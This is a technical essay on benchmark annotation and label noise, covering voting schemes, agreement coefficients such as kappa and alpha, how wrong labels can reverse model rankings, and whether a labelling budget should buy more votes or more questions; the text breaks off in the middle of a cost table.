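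Accepting every answer, rather than voting for one, makes sense when annotators give different correct answers. In a 25-person trial for Natural Questions, annotators gave 11 distinct, correct short answers to the question of where blood goes after the right ventricle, including "to the lungs", "the lungs" and "lungs". But this also lets careless answers into the list. If each of five annotators independently gives a wrong answer 10% of the time, 41% of the lists contain at least one. A wrong answer does harm only when a system returns the same one, which is most likely when the mistake is an easy one to make.

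The alternative is to vote on the answers. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), which added unanswerable questions to SQuAD, measured human accuracy by taking the majority vote over an average of 4.8 answers per question. It broke ties by preferring an answer to no answer, and then a shorter answer to a longer one.

### Keeping only questions that experts can answer

GPQA contains difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. Two other experts in the same field then tried to answer each question, and over all the questions collected they chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. The GPQA paper concludes that up to about 35% of the questions could be flawed, but that the true rate is probably lower because experts make mistakes on hard questions and two people in the same subfield may know different things. In a quarter of the disagreements,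 the expert described having made a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the 65% to 74% and lowers the upper bound to 26%.

Strictly, 35% isn't an upper bound on the share of flawed questions, because an expert can also match a wrong key by luck. Suppose experts guess among four options whenever a question is flawed. A 65% match rate would then mean that 47% of the questions were flawed if experts answered every sound question correctly, or 27% if they answered 80% of the sound questions correctly. The builders' conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on experts making a fair number of mistakes on sound questions.

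The Diamond subset of GPQA keeps only questions that both experts answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a clear mistake. It surely contains fewer flaws than the full set, but experts can agree on the answer to a flawed question. One GPQA question on quantum computing misuses a technical term and gives a wrong coefficient, but a physicist could still tell which option was meant to be correct.

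### Requiring a lead instead of a count

Under the margin rule from the previous section, builders collect votes until one label is δ votes ahead. A longer version of the analysis by Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis, *Theoretical Foundations of δ-margin Majority Voting for Quality Assurance*, gives formulas for its quality and cost. Let φ = *q*/(1 − *q*) be the odds that a vote is correct. The probability that the final label is correct is

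$$Q = \frac{\varphi^\delta}{1+\varphi^\delta}$$

and the average number of votes is

$$E[n] = \delta\,\frac{2Q-1}{2q-1}$$

Here is how a margin of two compares with a fixed panel of three:

| Worker accuracy | Panel of three: labels correct | Margin of two: labels correct | Margin of two: average votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 69.2% | 3.85 |
| 70% | 78.4% | 84.5% | 3.45 |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.1% | 2.94 |
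| 90% | 97.2% | 98.8% | 2.44 |

The margin rule gives better labels than a panel of three at every accuracy in the table. It also uses fewer votes once workers are right more than about 79% of the time, but more votes below that. A larger margin improves the labels further (98.5% correct at *q* = 0.8 and δ = 3, using 4.85 votes on average), except on items that mislead most workers. If workers are right only 35% of the time, a panel of three is right 28% of the time, a margin of two 22% and a margin of three 14%. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis suggest sending such items to experts or leaving them without a label.

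Practitioners on Mechanical Turk objected that a 7–2 vote is not as good as a 6–1 vote, although the lead is five in both. They are right when items differ in difficulty, because a longer contest suggests a harder item. Only when all items are equally hard does the label's reliability depend on the lead alone, as the formula assumes. In the earlier mixture, workers are right 85% of the time on most items and 35% of the time on a misleading tenth. If voting stops when one answer leads by two, the labels are correct 91% of the time after a 2–0 vote, 88% after 3–1 and 82% after 4–2. The full count is therefore worth storing with each label.

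### Agreement beyond chance

Dataset papers usually report how often annotators agreed as evidence that the labels are good. The simplest figure, raw agreement, is the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Two of the workers from the start of this section would label the 1,000 sentences like this (rounded):

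| | Second worker: yes | Second worker: no |
|---|---|---|
| First worker: yes | 34 | 53 |
| First worker: no | 53 | 859 |

The two workers agree on 89% of the sentences, but nearly all of that agreement is on non-answers. Of the 141 sentences that at least one of them ticked, both ticked only 34. Each worker ticked 8.75% of the sentences, and two people ticking that many at random would agree on 84% of the sentences (0.0875² + 0.9125²).

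Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the annotators achieved. With *A<sub>o</sub>* for observed agreement and *A<sub>e</sub>* for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e} = \frac{0.8938-0.8403}{1-0.8403} \approx 0.33$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement below chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example from earlier work in which 95% of the items belong to one category. Chance agreement is then 90.5%, so annotators who agree on 90% of the items do worse than chance.

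Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If half of the sentences were answers, the same two workers, with the same skill, would agree on only 79% of them, but kappa would rise to 0.58. So builders can't use kappa to compare the annotators of two datasets unless each label is about as common in one dataset as in the other.

Kappa also measures agreement between individual annotators, while the gold labels come from several. If two separate panels of three such workers each took a majority vote, their labels would agree with a kappa of 0.77, compared with 0.33 for two individuals. In *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures, James (2026) mentions k-rater reliability, which is designed for this case.

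Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D<sub>o</sub>* is the share of label pairs that differ when different people label the same item. *D<sub>e</sub>* is the share that differ when pairs are drawn at random from all the labels for all the items. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, so it suits crowd platforms, where few people label everything. It can also count some disagreements as smaller than others, so that 4 against 5 on a rating scale counts less than 1 against 5.

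Alpha and Cohen's kappa are approximately equal for two annotators with no missing labels, though James calls them mathematically equivalent. Kappa uses each annotator's own label frequencies to calculate chance agreement, while alpha pools them. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two annotators agree on 70 of 100 items, and one uses the first category 30 times and the other 40 times. Kappa is 0.348 and alpha is 0.344. Fleiss' kappa, a version for several annotators, also pools the frequencies and differs from alpha only by a small-sample correction. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) notes that this correction disappears as the number of items grows.

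### What a high kappa can hide

Many researchers treat a kappa of 0.8 as good and 0.67 as tolerable. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace this convention to a remark Krippendorff made in 1980 about a different problem, that of finding correlations between hand-coded variables. In question answering, labels can be good even when kappa is low. The two-round scheme turned votes from workers with a kappa of 0.33 into an answer key in which only 2% of the marked answers were false.

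Agreement can also rise while the labels get worse. Artstein and Poesio warn that two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. Suppose 40 of the 950 non-answers repeat the question's keywords so closely that every worker marks them as answers. Each worker is now less accurate, but kappa rises from 0.33 to 0.53 because the workers agree on those 40 mistakes. After a majority vote of three, about half of the marked answers are false.

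Reidsma and Carletta simulated the effect of such patterns on measured performance. They generated 3,000 items with known true labels, using five possible labels, and added annotation errors to produce kappa values from 0 to 1. They trained a neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the other 1,000 against both the flawed labels and the true ones. When the errors were random, the network did better on the true labels than on the flawed ones, even at low kappa. When the simulated annotators overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and at low kappa its score on the flawed labels was too high. This inflation began below a kappa of about 0.55 if the items' features predicted the true label very well, but it could occur even above 0.8 if they predicted it only weakly.

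Even a high kappa doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between a system that has picked up the annotators' habits and one that hasn't, because kappa measures how much annotators disagree, not in what way. Reidsma and Carletta recommend looking for patterns in the disagreements. One check is to take only the items on which two annotators disagreed and test whether one annotator's label predicts the other's. If it does, the errors have a pattern, although the test can miss some.

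A single coefficient for a whole benchmark can also hide where the disagreement is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) sorts the items of several software-engineering benchmarks by how far their annotators agreed. For summaries of code, alpha was between 0.50 and 0.75, and only 3–12% of the items were in the lowest-agreement group. For commit messages, which describe a change to a program, 45–50% of the items were in that group, with an alpha of 0.24–0.40. The low alphas partly result from sorting the items by agreement, so the share of items in the group is more informative.

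### Does a strict threshold make a better benchmark?

The argument for requiring strong agreement is that a question without an agreed answer can't measure much. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with several correct options, kept a question only if more than 80% of five annotators (read literally, all five) found it clearly written. At least two experienced annotators then checked the answer to each of the 1,650 remaining questions, and a third settled disagreements. They discarded 47 questions for ambiguity or disagreement and 46 for other quality problems. But the annotators saw the original answer and the answers of four language models, so they may have agreed partly because they had read the same answers.

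The argument against requiring high agreement is that people also disagree about hard but sound questions. In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, 48 are sound and fairly easy, 32 are sound and hard, and 20 are flawed. Experts correctly answer 95% of the easy questions and 70% of the hard ones, and they guess among four options on the flawed ones.

| Rule | Questions kept | Flawed, as share of those kept | Hard, as share of the sound ones |
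|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100 | 20% | 40% |
| At least one of two experts right | 86 | 10% | 38% |
| Both experts right | 60 | 2% | 27% |

The strictest agreement rule removes almost all the flawed questions but also half of the hard ones. If two systems differ mainly on hard questions, they are harder to tell apart on the cleaner benchmark.

GPQA suggests that if experts agree on 74% of its unfiltered questions, a score of up to 74% can count as knowledge of the subject, while further improvement may increasingly reflect skill at predicting the question writers' mistakes. This assumes that systems learn to answer the sound questions before they learn to match the flawed answer keys, which seems plausible for random errors but less so for popular misconceptions.

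When questions are ambiguous, a strict agreement threshold removes correct answers as well as errors. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) asked workers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions from NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions in which systems must find the answer without being given a page. For each development and test question, two workers searched separately and, unless their results matched exactly, a third checked and combined them. In the test set, 56% of the questions had more than one answer. In the original annotations for those test questions, two annotators' answers matched as strings only 49.2% of the time.

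Natural Questions annotators were told to reject ambiguous questions, but they had to decide before they saw the page, and the ambiguity often becomes clear only after reading it. For example, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas on 16 November, so "when did it come out" has two answers. In a sample of 100 items, 39% were unclear about which event the question meant, 27% about which property (such as whether an episode count includes a special), and 23% about which person or thing (such as which of two American football players called Clay Matthews). An item could have more than one of these problems.

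In one experiment, *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) reasonably uses only the unambiguous questions in NQ-Open, so that any uncertainty a system has is about the answer, not the question. It then studies the ambiguous questions separately. But a general benchmark that left out ambiguous questions would lose more than half of its test questions and exclude a normal part of what people ask.

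The omission can affect which system looks better. Min and colleagues compared their own system, SpanSeqGen, which writes out a series of answers, with an earlier one by Karpukhin and colleagues that selects spans from passages. Both were trained on NQ-Open's single answers. SpanSeqGen scored higher on the NQ-Open test set, with 42.2% exact match against 41.5%, but lower on the questions with several answers, with an F1 of 20.7 against 23.2. Min and colleagues suspect that their method of getting several answers from each system put SpanSeqGen at a disadvantage, so the reversal may not be due to the questions alone.

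Benchmark builders can record disagreement instead of removing it. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) uses alpha to divide the questions in a benchmark for models that process both images and text. If alpha is at least 0.667, the majority vote is the gold label. Otherwise, the gold standard is the whole distribution of human answers, and the paper scores systems by how close their probabilities come to it. One of its measures is the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the two distributions. If six of ten people chose A and four chose B, a system that gives them 60% and 40% scores 0, the best possible result, and one that is certain of A scores 0.4² + 0.4², or 0.32. Other researchers keep the individual answers and score a system against each annotator separately.

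However, a distribution preserves mistakes along with legitimate differences. If two people in ten chose B, they may have had a defensible reading or misread the question. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) separates the possible causes of disagreement by where the fault lies. Annotators who ignored the instructions need feedback or replacement. Instructions that leave the answer open need rewriting, and an item that doesn't contain enough information needs repair or removal. Some questions depend on the annotator's values. According to research the paper cites, managers of annotation projects often treat all low agreement as annotator error, although widespread disagreement more likely comes from the instructions or the data.

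Finding the cause of a disagreement usually means reading the disputed items. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over long texts, had three annotators check 200 questions. The majority confirmed the benchmark's answer on 173, contradicted it on 8 and was unsure on 19. Adjudicators then reviewed the 27 unconfirmed questions, found 7 of them ambiguous, and reworded those instead of dropping them. They did the same with 22 questions that annotators had answered wrongly in a test of human performance. Nineteen of those were annotator errors, three were ambiguous, and none had a wrong answer in the key. Discarding every question that annotators got wrong would have removed 19 sound questions along with the three ambiguous ones.

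## When can label noise reverse a ranking?

Every voting scheme leaves some wrong labels in the answer key. Whether they reverse the ranking of two systems depends partly on how many there are, but mostly on which questions they affect.

### Errors unrelated to the systems

When two systems, A and B, answer a benchmark of yes/no questions, only the questions they answer differently affect the comparison, and exactly one system is right on each of these. Let *a* be the share of all questions on which only A is right, and *b* the share on which only B is right. A's true lead is *e* = *a* − *b*.

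Now suppose that each label is correct with probability *q*, whatever the question and whatever the systems answered. If the label on a yes/no question is wrong, the point goes to the system that was wrong. So A gets the point on a share *q* of the questions that only A answered correctly, and on a share 1 − *q* of those that only B answered correctly. The same holds for B in reverse, and A's average measured lead is

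$$[qa + (1-q)b] - [qb + (1-q)a] = (2q-1)(a-b) = (2q-1)e$$

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, derive the same expression while proving a theorem about how to allocate a labelling budget. As long as labels are right more than half the time, A stays ahead on average, but its lead shrinks. A true lead of five points becomes four if 90% of the labels are right, and one if 60% are.

A smaller gap takes more questions to detect. Over *n* questions, A's lead averages *n*(2*q* − 1)*e* questions, and chance moves it up or down by about √(*nd*), where *d* = *a* + *b* is the share of questions on which the systems differ. Label errors don't change *d*, because they affect only which system gets the point. To keep the lead as large relative to chance as it would be with correct labels, *n* must grow by a factor of 1/(2*q* − 1)².

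| Share of labels that are right | Share of the true gap that remains | Questions needed, compared with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 1.23 times |
| 90% | 80% | 1.56 times |
| 80% | 60% | 2.78 times |
| 70% | 40% | 6.25 times |
| 60% | 20% | 25 times |

For example, if A alone is right on 10% of the questions and B alone on 7%, a benchmark with perfect labels needs about 510 questions for a 95% chance of ranking A first. If only 90% of the labels are right, it needs about 800.

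Simulations with random errors usually find stable rankings, as this calculation predicts. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which ranks language models by safety and cultural sensitivity in different countries, reports 1,000 simulations that flipped labels at random, at rates based on observed disagreement. The average Spearman correlation with the original ranking was between 0.933 and 0.975. The paper notes that this does not rule out systematic bias, which random flips can't reproduce.

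### Errors that favour one system

Now let the labels be more accurate on some questions than on others. Write *q<sub>A</sub>* for the label accuracy on the questions that only A answers correctly, and *q<sub>B</sub>* for the accuracy on those that only B answers correctly. By the same reasoning as before, A's average measured lead is

$$(2q_A-1)\,a - (2q_B-1)\,b$$

If both accuracies are above one half, the better system A comes out behind when

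$$\frac{2q_A-1}{2q_B-1} < \frac{b}{a}$$

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 yes/no questions. A alone is right on 100 of them and B alone on 70.

| Questions | Number | Correct labels | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A is right | 100 | 70 | 70 | 30 |
| Only B is right | 70 | 63 | 7 | 63 |
| Total | 170 | 133 | 77 | 93 |

A truly leads by 30 questions, but the benchmark puts B ahead by 16. In the formula, 0.4/0.8 is 0.5, which is less than 70/100. This reversal takes only 37 wrong labels. If the labels on the other 830 questions are all correct, the answer key is 96.3% accurate. An error rate of 3.7% is ordinary. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten widely used test sets.

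If the labels on B's 70 questions stay 90% right, the two systems tie when 78 of the labels on A's 100 questions are right. The closer the systems' scores, the smaller the difference in label accuracy that can reverse their order. If B alone were scored right on 98 questions instead of 70, A would fall behind as soon as the labels on its questions were less than 89.2% right, compared with 90% on B's. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a paper on programs that decide which meaning of a word a sentence uses, makes this point about its own benchmarks, where the few percent of wrong labels start to decide the order when the leading systems are within a point of each other.

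Adding questions of the same kind makes the wrong order more likely. With 10,000 questions, B would lead by about 160, and the wrong order would be almost certain. Extra votes may help if the wrong labels are independent mistakes. Suppose each worker is right 70% of the time on A's questions and 90% on B's. With a majority of five votes, B still leads by about one question, and with seven, A leads by about five. But if most workers would mislabel 30 of A's questions, more votes won't fix those labels.

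Uneven errors can also exaggerate a true lead. If the labels are 90% right on the 100 questions that only A gets right and 70% right on the 70 that only B gets right, A's measured lead is 52 questions instead of 30. Dorner and Hardt think labels are usually less accurate on the questions that only the worse system gets right, because a question that the better system gets wrong is probably hard, and annotators make more mistakes on hard questions. Their theorem assumes that labels are at least as accurate on the questions that only the better system gets right as on those that only the worse system gets right.

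This is reasonable if the better system wins mostly on easy and medium questions. It is less convincing for two strong systems, where the better one may be ahead because it can answer hard questions. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two systems, C and D, that shows how this alone can reverse a ranking. The correct answer to each question is the one that most people would give, and the label is the majority vote of three raters.

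| Share of questions | Raters who give the correct answer | Three-rater majority correct | C is right on | D is right on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 99.5% | 18% | 12% |
| 40% | 90% | 97.2% | 24% | 32% |
| 40% | 54% | 56.0% | 32% | 20% |
| 100% | | | 74% | 64% |

The last two columns are shares of all questions. C's largest advantage, 12 points, is on the questions where the raters' majority is little better than a coin flip, so it shrinks to 1.4 points in the measured scores. D's eight-point advantage on the clearer questions in the second row shrinks only to 7.6. C's measured score is 63.14% and D's is 63.31%, so D ranks higher even though C's true score is ten points higher and neither system has copied the raters' mistakes.

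### What causes the pattern

The best-known cause of a reversal is training data with the same kinds of annotation errors as the test set. Northcutt and colleagues studied this with 34 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. A program flagged suspicious labels, and five crowd workers checked each one. On images where the workers agreed on a different label, the models that scored best against the original labels scored worst against the corrected ones. The large network NASNet fell from first to 29th, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the annotators' systematic errors more fully, and that researchers may have chosen newer designs by their scores on the flawed labels.

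The method probably accounts for part of the size of this reversal. The program flagged images using the predictions of the network ResNet-50, and offered the workers the alternative label that ResNet-50 predicted. Images on which ResNet-50 repeated the wrong label were less likely to be in the sample. This favours ResNet-50, which rose to second place, and probably its close relative ResNet-18. The corrected images made up only 2.9% of the test set that Northcutt and colleagues used for the comparison, so the ranking over the whole set hardly changed. To see what would happen on noisier data, they removed correctly labeled images at random. ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on corrected accuracy once mislabeled images made up 9% of the set.

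A system may also have seen the test labels themselves, and so get credit for matching wrong labels that it could hardly have guessed. Land and Bikel looked for this among reward models, which score candidate answers and help to train other models. On benchmarks of human preferences, one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched 78% of the labels they had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. They can't tell whether its training data contained the benchmark items or whether its builders had tuned it too closely to public benchmarks. The word-sense paper proposes another check. A system that has memorised the published labels should lose accuracy on items whose labels have been corrected, because it will keep giving the old answers.

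Label errors can favor a system even without data leakage if people and the system take the same shortcut. If workers tick sentences that merely repeat the question's keywords, a system that matches keywords gains credit, while one that reads properly loses it. Shared errors are even more likely when language models supply the labels. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) lists features that such models share, including training text, synthetic data and alignment procedures, and concludes that their errors may depend on each other to any degree.

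Finally, a strong system may be right where the annotators were wrong. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) looked for labeling errors in the test set of HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired chatbot replies in which people marked the better reply. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, confirmed 191 errors. Three other language models disagreed with the human label on 73% to 83% of these pairs, so they lost points for choosing what was probably the better reply. But all the judges here are language models, and they may share preferences that people don't have.

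*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) shows both effects in a single model. It examines image benchmarks whose builders kept the images that earlier models had failed on, which also collects mislabeled images. The best of 103 models scored 62.5%. Accepting corrected labels alongside the original ones raised its score to 70.5%. But the model had also received credit for naming things that were not in the picture. The corrections turned 26% of its errors into successes and 13% of its successes into errors, which would leave a net gain of less than two points on a score of 62.5%. Most of the other models presumably gained and lost points in the same way, since the corrections changed rankings less than accuracy. In one comparison, models in the top ten moved by at most two places.

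### Multiple-choice and open answers

On a yes/no question, a wrong label always gives the point to the system that was wrong. On a multiple-choice question with four options, the wrong system gets the point only if it chose the same wrong option as the key, which happens with probability *s*. Leaving aside questions on which both systems are wrong, label errors unrelated to the systems then shrink the gap by a factor of *q* − (1 − *q*)*s*, compared with 2*q* − 1 on yes/no questions. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options, *s* is 1/3, and labels that are 90% right keep 87% of the gap, compared with 80% on yes/no questions. For open answers, two independent mistakes rarely match, so *s* is close to 0, a wrong label usually gives neither system the point, and about 90% of the gap remains.

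This makes reversals harder. In the earlier example, A alone is right on 100 questions and B alone on 70, and the numbers of correct labels stay the same here.

| Type of question | Points for A | Points for B | Measured leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no (*s* = 1) | 77 | 93 | B by 16 |
| Four options, errors spread evenly (*s* = 1/3) | 72.3 | 73 | B by 0.7 |
| Open answers, no matching errors (*s* = 0) | 70 | 63 | A by 7 |

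The value of *s* depends on the system. If B has learned the annotators' habits and repeats 60% of the key's mistakes, while A's wrong answers are spread evenly, B leads by 8.7 questions on the multiple-choice version. Open answers can also have a high *s* when the mistake is common, as with Jack Nicholson's Oscar.

With multiple choice, label errors can also change the gap between two systems on questions that both get wrong. Two systems that are both wrong on a yes/no question must have given the same answer, but with four options they can give different wrong answers, and a wrong key may match only one of them. Suppose both systems are wrong on 200 questions, and the key is wrong on 20 of these. If B's answer matches the key on 12 of the 20 and A's on four, B gains another eight points on A without answering any of them correctly.

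With open answers, the bigger risk is a key that omits correct answers. If the key includes only 60 of A's 100 correct answers but 65 of B's 70, B ranks above A even though none of B's wrong answers is marked correct. This could easily happen if A tends to give less common correct answers, or longer wordings that the annotators didn't think of.

*BenchMarker* (2026) compared the ranks of ten language models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks before and after removing flawed questions. Removing questions with writing errors moved models by up to two places, more than removing the same number at random did. Removing questions that had probably appeared in training data, or that models could answer by a shortcut, changed no ranks. Correcting answers has produced larger reversals on BIRD, a benchmark where systems translate questions into database queries.

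### Why nobody can simply correct the scores

If label errors are unrelated to a system's errors, the true score is easy to recover. On yes/no questions, a system with true accuracy *p* has a measured accuracy of *m* = *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*), so

$$p = \frac{m-(1-q)}{2q-1}$$

With labels that are 90% right, a measured score of 82% corresponds to a true score of 90%. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, worked out an estimate for this case, assuming that the labeller's error rate is known and that the labeller and the system are statistically independent.

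Even when the correction is valid, it is of little use for ranking because it applies the same increasing function to every system's score, which widens the gaps but never changes the order. The measured order is already right on average if the errors are independent; otherwise, both the measured and corrected scores can be in the wrong order.

Resnick and colleagues show how far off a corrected score can be. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 yes/no questions and 100 of the labels are wrong. A perfect system agrees with the other 900 labels and scores 90%. A second system repeats all 100 wrong labels and makes 100 mistakes on the other questions. It also scores 90%, although its true accuracy is 80%. The correction formula assigns both systems a true accuracy of 100%. Knowing the labels' exact error rate doesn't prevent this, because a system's score also depends on how many of the wrong labels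 it repeats.

Without an assumption about shared errors, a measured score gives only a range for the true score, here from 80% to 100%. Lam and Stork also derive bounds for systems that are not independent of the labeller. The ranges for two systems can overlap almost completely. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, give the example of two spam filters and labels of which 6% are wrong. A filter that is wrong on 0.5% of messages may have a measured error rate anywhere from 5.5% to 6.5%, and one that is wrong on 1% may have one from 5% to 7%, so the worse filter can look better.

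Assuming a direction for the dependence narrows the range. Medical researchers face the same problem when they judge a new diagnostic test against an imperfect older one. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) finds that assuming the two tests tend to be wrong together lowers only the upper end of the range. In the 1,000-question example, if the system repeats at least half of the 100 wrong labels, its true accuracy is between 80% and 90%.

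It seems reasonable to assume that careless slips, such as a worker's misclick, are independent of a system's answers. Misleading questions, hard questions and shared training data all break this assumption, and Resnick and colleagues consider it generally unsafe. According to Su's 2024 review, *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, Holodnak and colleagues found in 2018 that accuracy estimates that assume independent labellers become less reliable as the labellers' errors grow more dependent. Su's method allows labellers to depend on each other, but it still treats their labels as independent of the system's answers once the correct answer is fixed.

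Sometimes the scores are inconsistent with the assumption. If 90% of the labels are right and a system scores 93%, the formula gives a true accuracy of 104%. On a large benchmark, this means that the system shares some of the labels' errors or that more of the labels are right than the builders thought.

Cormack and Kołcz had more success comparing systems directly. For every pair among 17 filters, they took only the messages on which the two disagreed and counted which filter matched a separate set of labels more often. They used about 80,000 messages and three sets of labels, two from volunteers and a more careful one from the organisers of the evaluation. The measured scores differed greatly between label sets. The best filter had an error rate of 6.76% against one set of volunteer labels and 1.82% against the organisers' labels. But the rankings were nearly the same with all three sets,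 and none of the differences between the rankings was statistically significant.

Cormack and Kołcz say that the person or label set that settles the disagreements only has to be right more often than chance. By the condition derived above, that is not always enough. Labels that are right 70% of the time on A's questions and 90% of the time on B's can still put the wrong system first.

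## Should a labelling budget buy more votes or more questions?

A builder who can pay for 1,500 votes can buy three votes on each of 500 questions or one vote on each of 1,500. Dorner and Hardt (last revised April 2026) prove that one vote per question is usually the better choice if the test set is meant to find the better of two systems. Most builders collect several votes per question, because a majority is right more often than a single worker.

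### One label per item

The theorem concerns binary classifiers, which answer yes or no to each item, for example whether a sentence answers a question. The builder of a test set knows only that one of two classifiers is more accurate than the other. With a budget of *k* votes, the builder draws *n* items at random and collects *m* independent votes on each, so that *k* = *mn*. The majority vote becomes the gold label, and the classifier with the higher accuracy on the test set wins. According to the theorem, once the budget is large enough, the better classifier is most likely to win when each item gets one vote (*m* = 1). Only odd values of *m* matter, because adding a vote to an odd number creates ties without making the majority more accurate.

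Take the two systems from the previous section, where A alone is right on 10% of the items and B alone on 7%. Suppose each vote is right 80% of the time and the builder has 1,500 votes. A coin flip decides ties between the systems.

| Votes per item | Items | Labels that are right | A's average lead, in items | Typical chance variation, in items | Chance that A ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
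| 1 | 1,500 | 80.0% | 27.0 | 16.0 | 95% |
| 3 | 500 | 89.6% | 11.9 | 9.2 | 90% |
| 5 | 300 | 94.2% | 8.0 | 7.1 | 87% |

Wrong labels shrink A's measured lead. Three votes per item preserve 79% of the true lead and one vote preserves 60%, so the extra votes make the measured lead per item 1.32 times as large. But they also cut the number of items to a third, which makes the chance variation in that lead √3, or 1.73, times as large. The systems also agree on 83% of the items, and extra votes on those items can't affect the comparison.

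Dorner and Hardt first check whether this holds for workers of any accuracy. They use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. If *Q* is the accuracy of the final label and *e* is A's true lead, the inequality gives

$$P(\text{A is not ahead}) \le \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,n\,(2Q-1)^2 e^2\right)$$

Three votes on a third of the items give a lower limit than single votes only if they enlarge the measured lead by more than √3. For a worker accuracy of *q*, they enlarge it by

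$$\frac{2Q-1}{2q-1} = 1 + 2q(1-q)$$

This never exceeds 1.5, a value it approaches when the workers barely do better than chance. Larger panels fail the same test, since Dorner and Hardt show that *m* votes enlarge the lead by at most about 0.44 + 0.80√(*m* − 1), which is below √*m* for every panel of three or more.

This is not yet a proof. The inequality gives only an upper limit on the chance of error, and the limit could be closer to the truth for one scheme than for the other. Dorner and Hardt therefore turn to Cramér's theorem, a result about rare events that gives the actual rate at which the chance of error falls. Let *x* be the probability that A gains a point on B on a given item, *y* the probability that B gains one on A, and *z* the probability that neither does. For large *n*, the chance of error shrinks roughly like

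$$\left(2\sqrt{xy}+z\right)^n$$

In the example, an item with one vote multiplies the chance of error by 0.99904, and an item with three votes reduces it further, multiplying it by 0.99833. But for the same money the builder could have three items with one vote each, which together multiply the chance of error by 0.99714. At *q* = 0.5 every vote is a coin flip, so neither option reduces the chance of error. Most of the proof shows that the advantage of single labels grows as *q* rises above 0.5.

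Cramér's theorem guarantees the advantage of single labels only for large test sets. In one of Dorner and Hardt's examples, where the classifiers are right 70% and 80% of the time and votes are right 75% of the time, the guarantee starts at about 1,800 votes. They conjecture that the result holds for test sets of any size. To test this, they computed exact probabilities for almost five billion combinations of classifier accuracy, label accuracy, panel size and number of items, from 1 item to 1,001. Under their assumptions, single labels were never worse, apart from differences of around one part in a trillion, which they attribute to rounding.

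The advantage of labelling more questions is larger when a benchmark compares many systems. Suppose that the best system is 85% accurate, every rival is at most 75% accurate, and votes are right 75% of the time. Dorner and Hardt calculate that one vote on each of 1,500 items is enough to rank the best system first among more than 17 with 95% confidence. By the same formula, three votes on each of 500 items are enough for only about three systems.

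### When the theorem does not apply

The theorem assumes that votes on every item are right more often than not and that workers' errors on the same item are independent. It also assumes, as in the previous section, that labels are at least as accurate on questions only the better system gets right as on questions only the worse one gets right. When this assumption fails, voting can rank two systems correctly where single labels rank them wrongly. In the earlier reversal example, workers are right 70% of the time on questions only A, the better system, gets right, and 90% on those only B gets right. With 7,000 votes, single labels would put A first less than 1% of the time. Seven votes on each of 1,000 questions would put A first about 65% of the time, and more questions with seven votes each would raise this further. But single labels still did better in two-thirds of the cases in the numerical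 search that broke this assumption, so a small difference in label accuracy is not a reason to buy more votes.

Another assumption concerns item difficulty. Voting improves the labels less when workers' accuracy varies from item to item, as in the earlier example with misleading items. This normally strengthens the case for single labels, but it can weaken it if the variation lies mostly in the items that only the worse system gets right, because voting then mainly improves the labels on items that the better system gets right.

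Dorner and Hardt name two more exceptions. First, a builder may need the score itself, for instance to report that a system answers 90% of the questions correctly. On a yes/no task, a perfect system scores only 80% against single labels that are right 80% of the time, and 89.6% against a vote of three. Second, the items may be expensive, and the theorem doesn't include their cost.

They also advise builders to collect several votes on a small sample first, to find unclear instructions and unsuitable workers. If every item has only one vote, nobody can measure agreement or notice that a worker is guessing. The result concerns only test sets, and the evidence on repeated labels for training data is mixed.

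### When questions cost money

In question answering, items often do cost money. The Hoeffding bound gives a rough way to take this into account. The bound depends on the number of items multiplied by (2*Q* − 1)², and the number of items is the budget divided by the cost of one item. A labelling scheme's value per unit of money is therefore

$$\frac{(2Q-1)^2}{c+v}$$

where *v* is the average number of votes per item and *c* is the cost of a question, measured in votes. The table assumes that each vote is right 80% of the time. The tie-breaker scheme buys two votes and adds a third only if they differ. The margin-of-two rule, described earlier, buys votes until one label leads by two.

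| Scheme | Average votes | Labels right | Question free | Question costs 1 vote | Question costs 2 votes | Question costs 5 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
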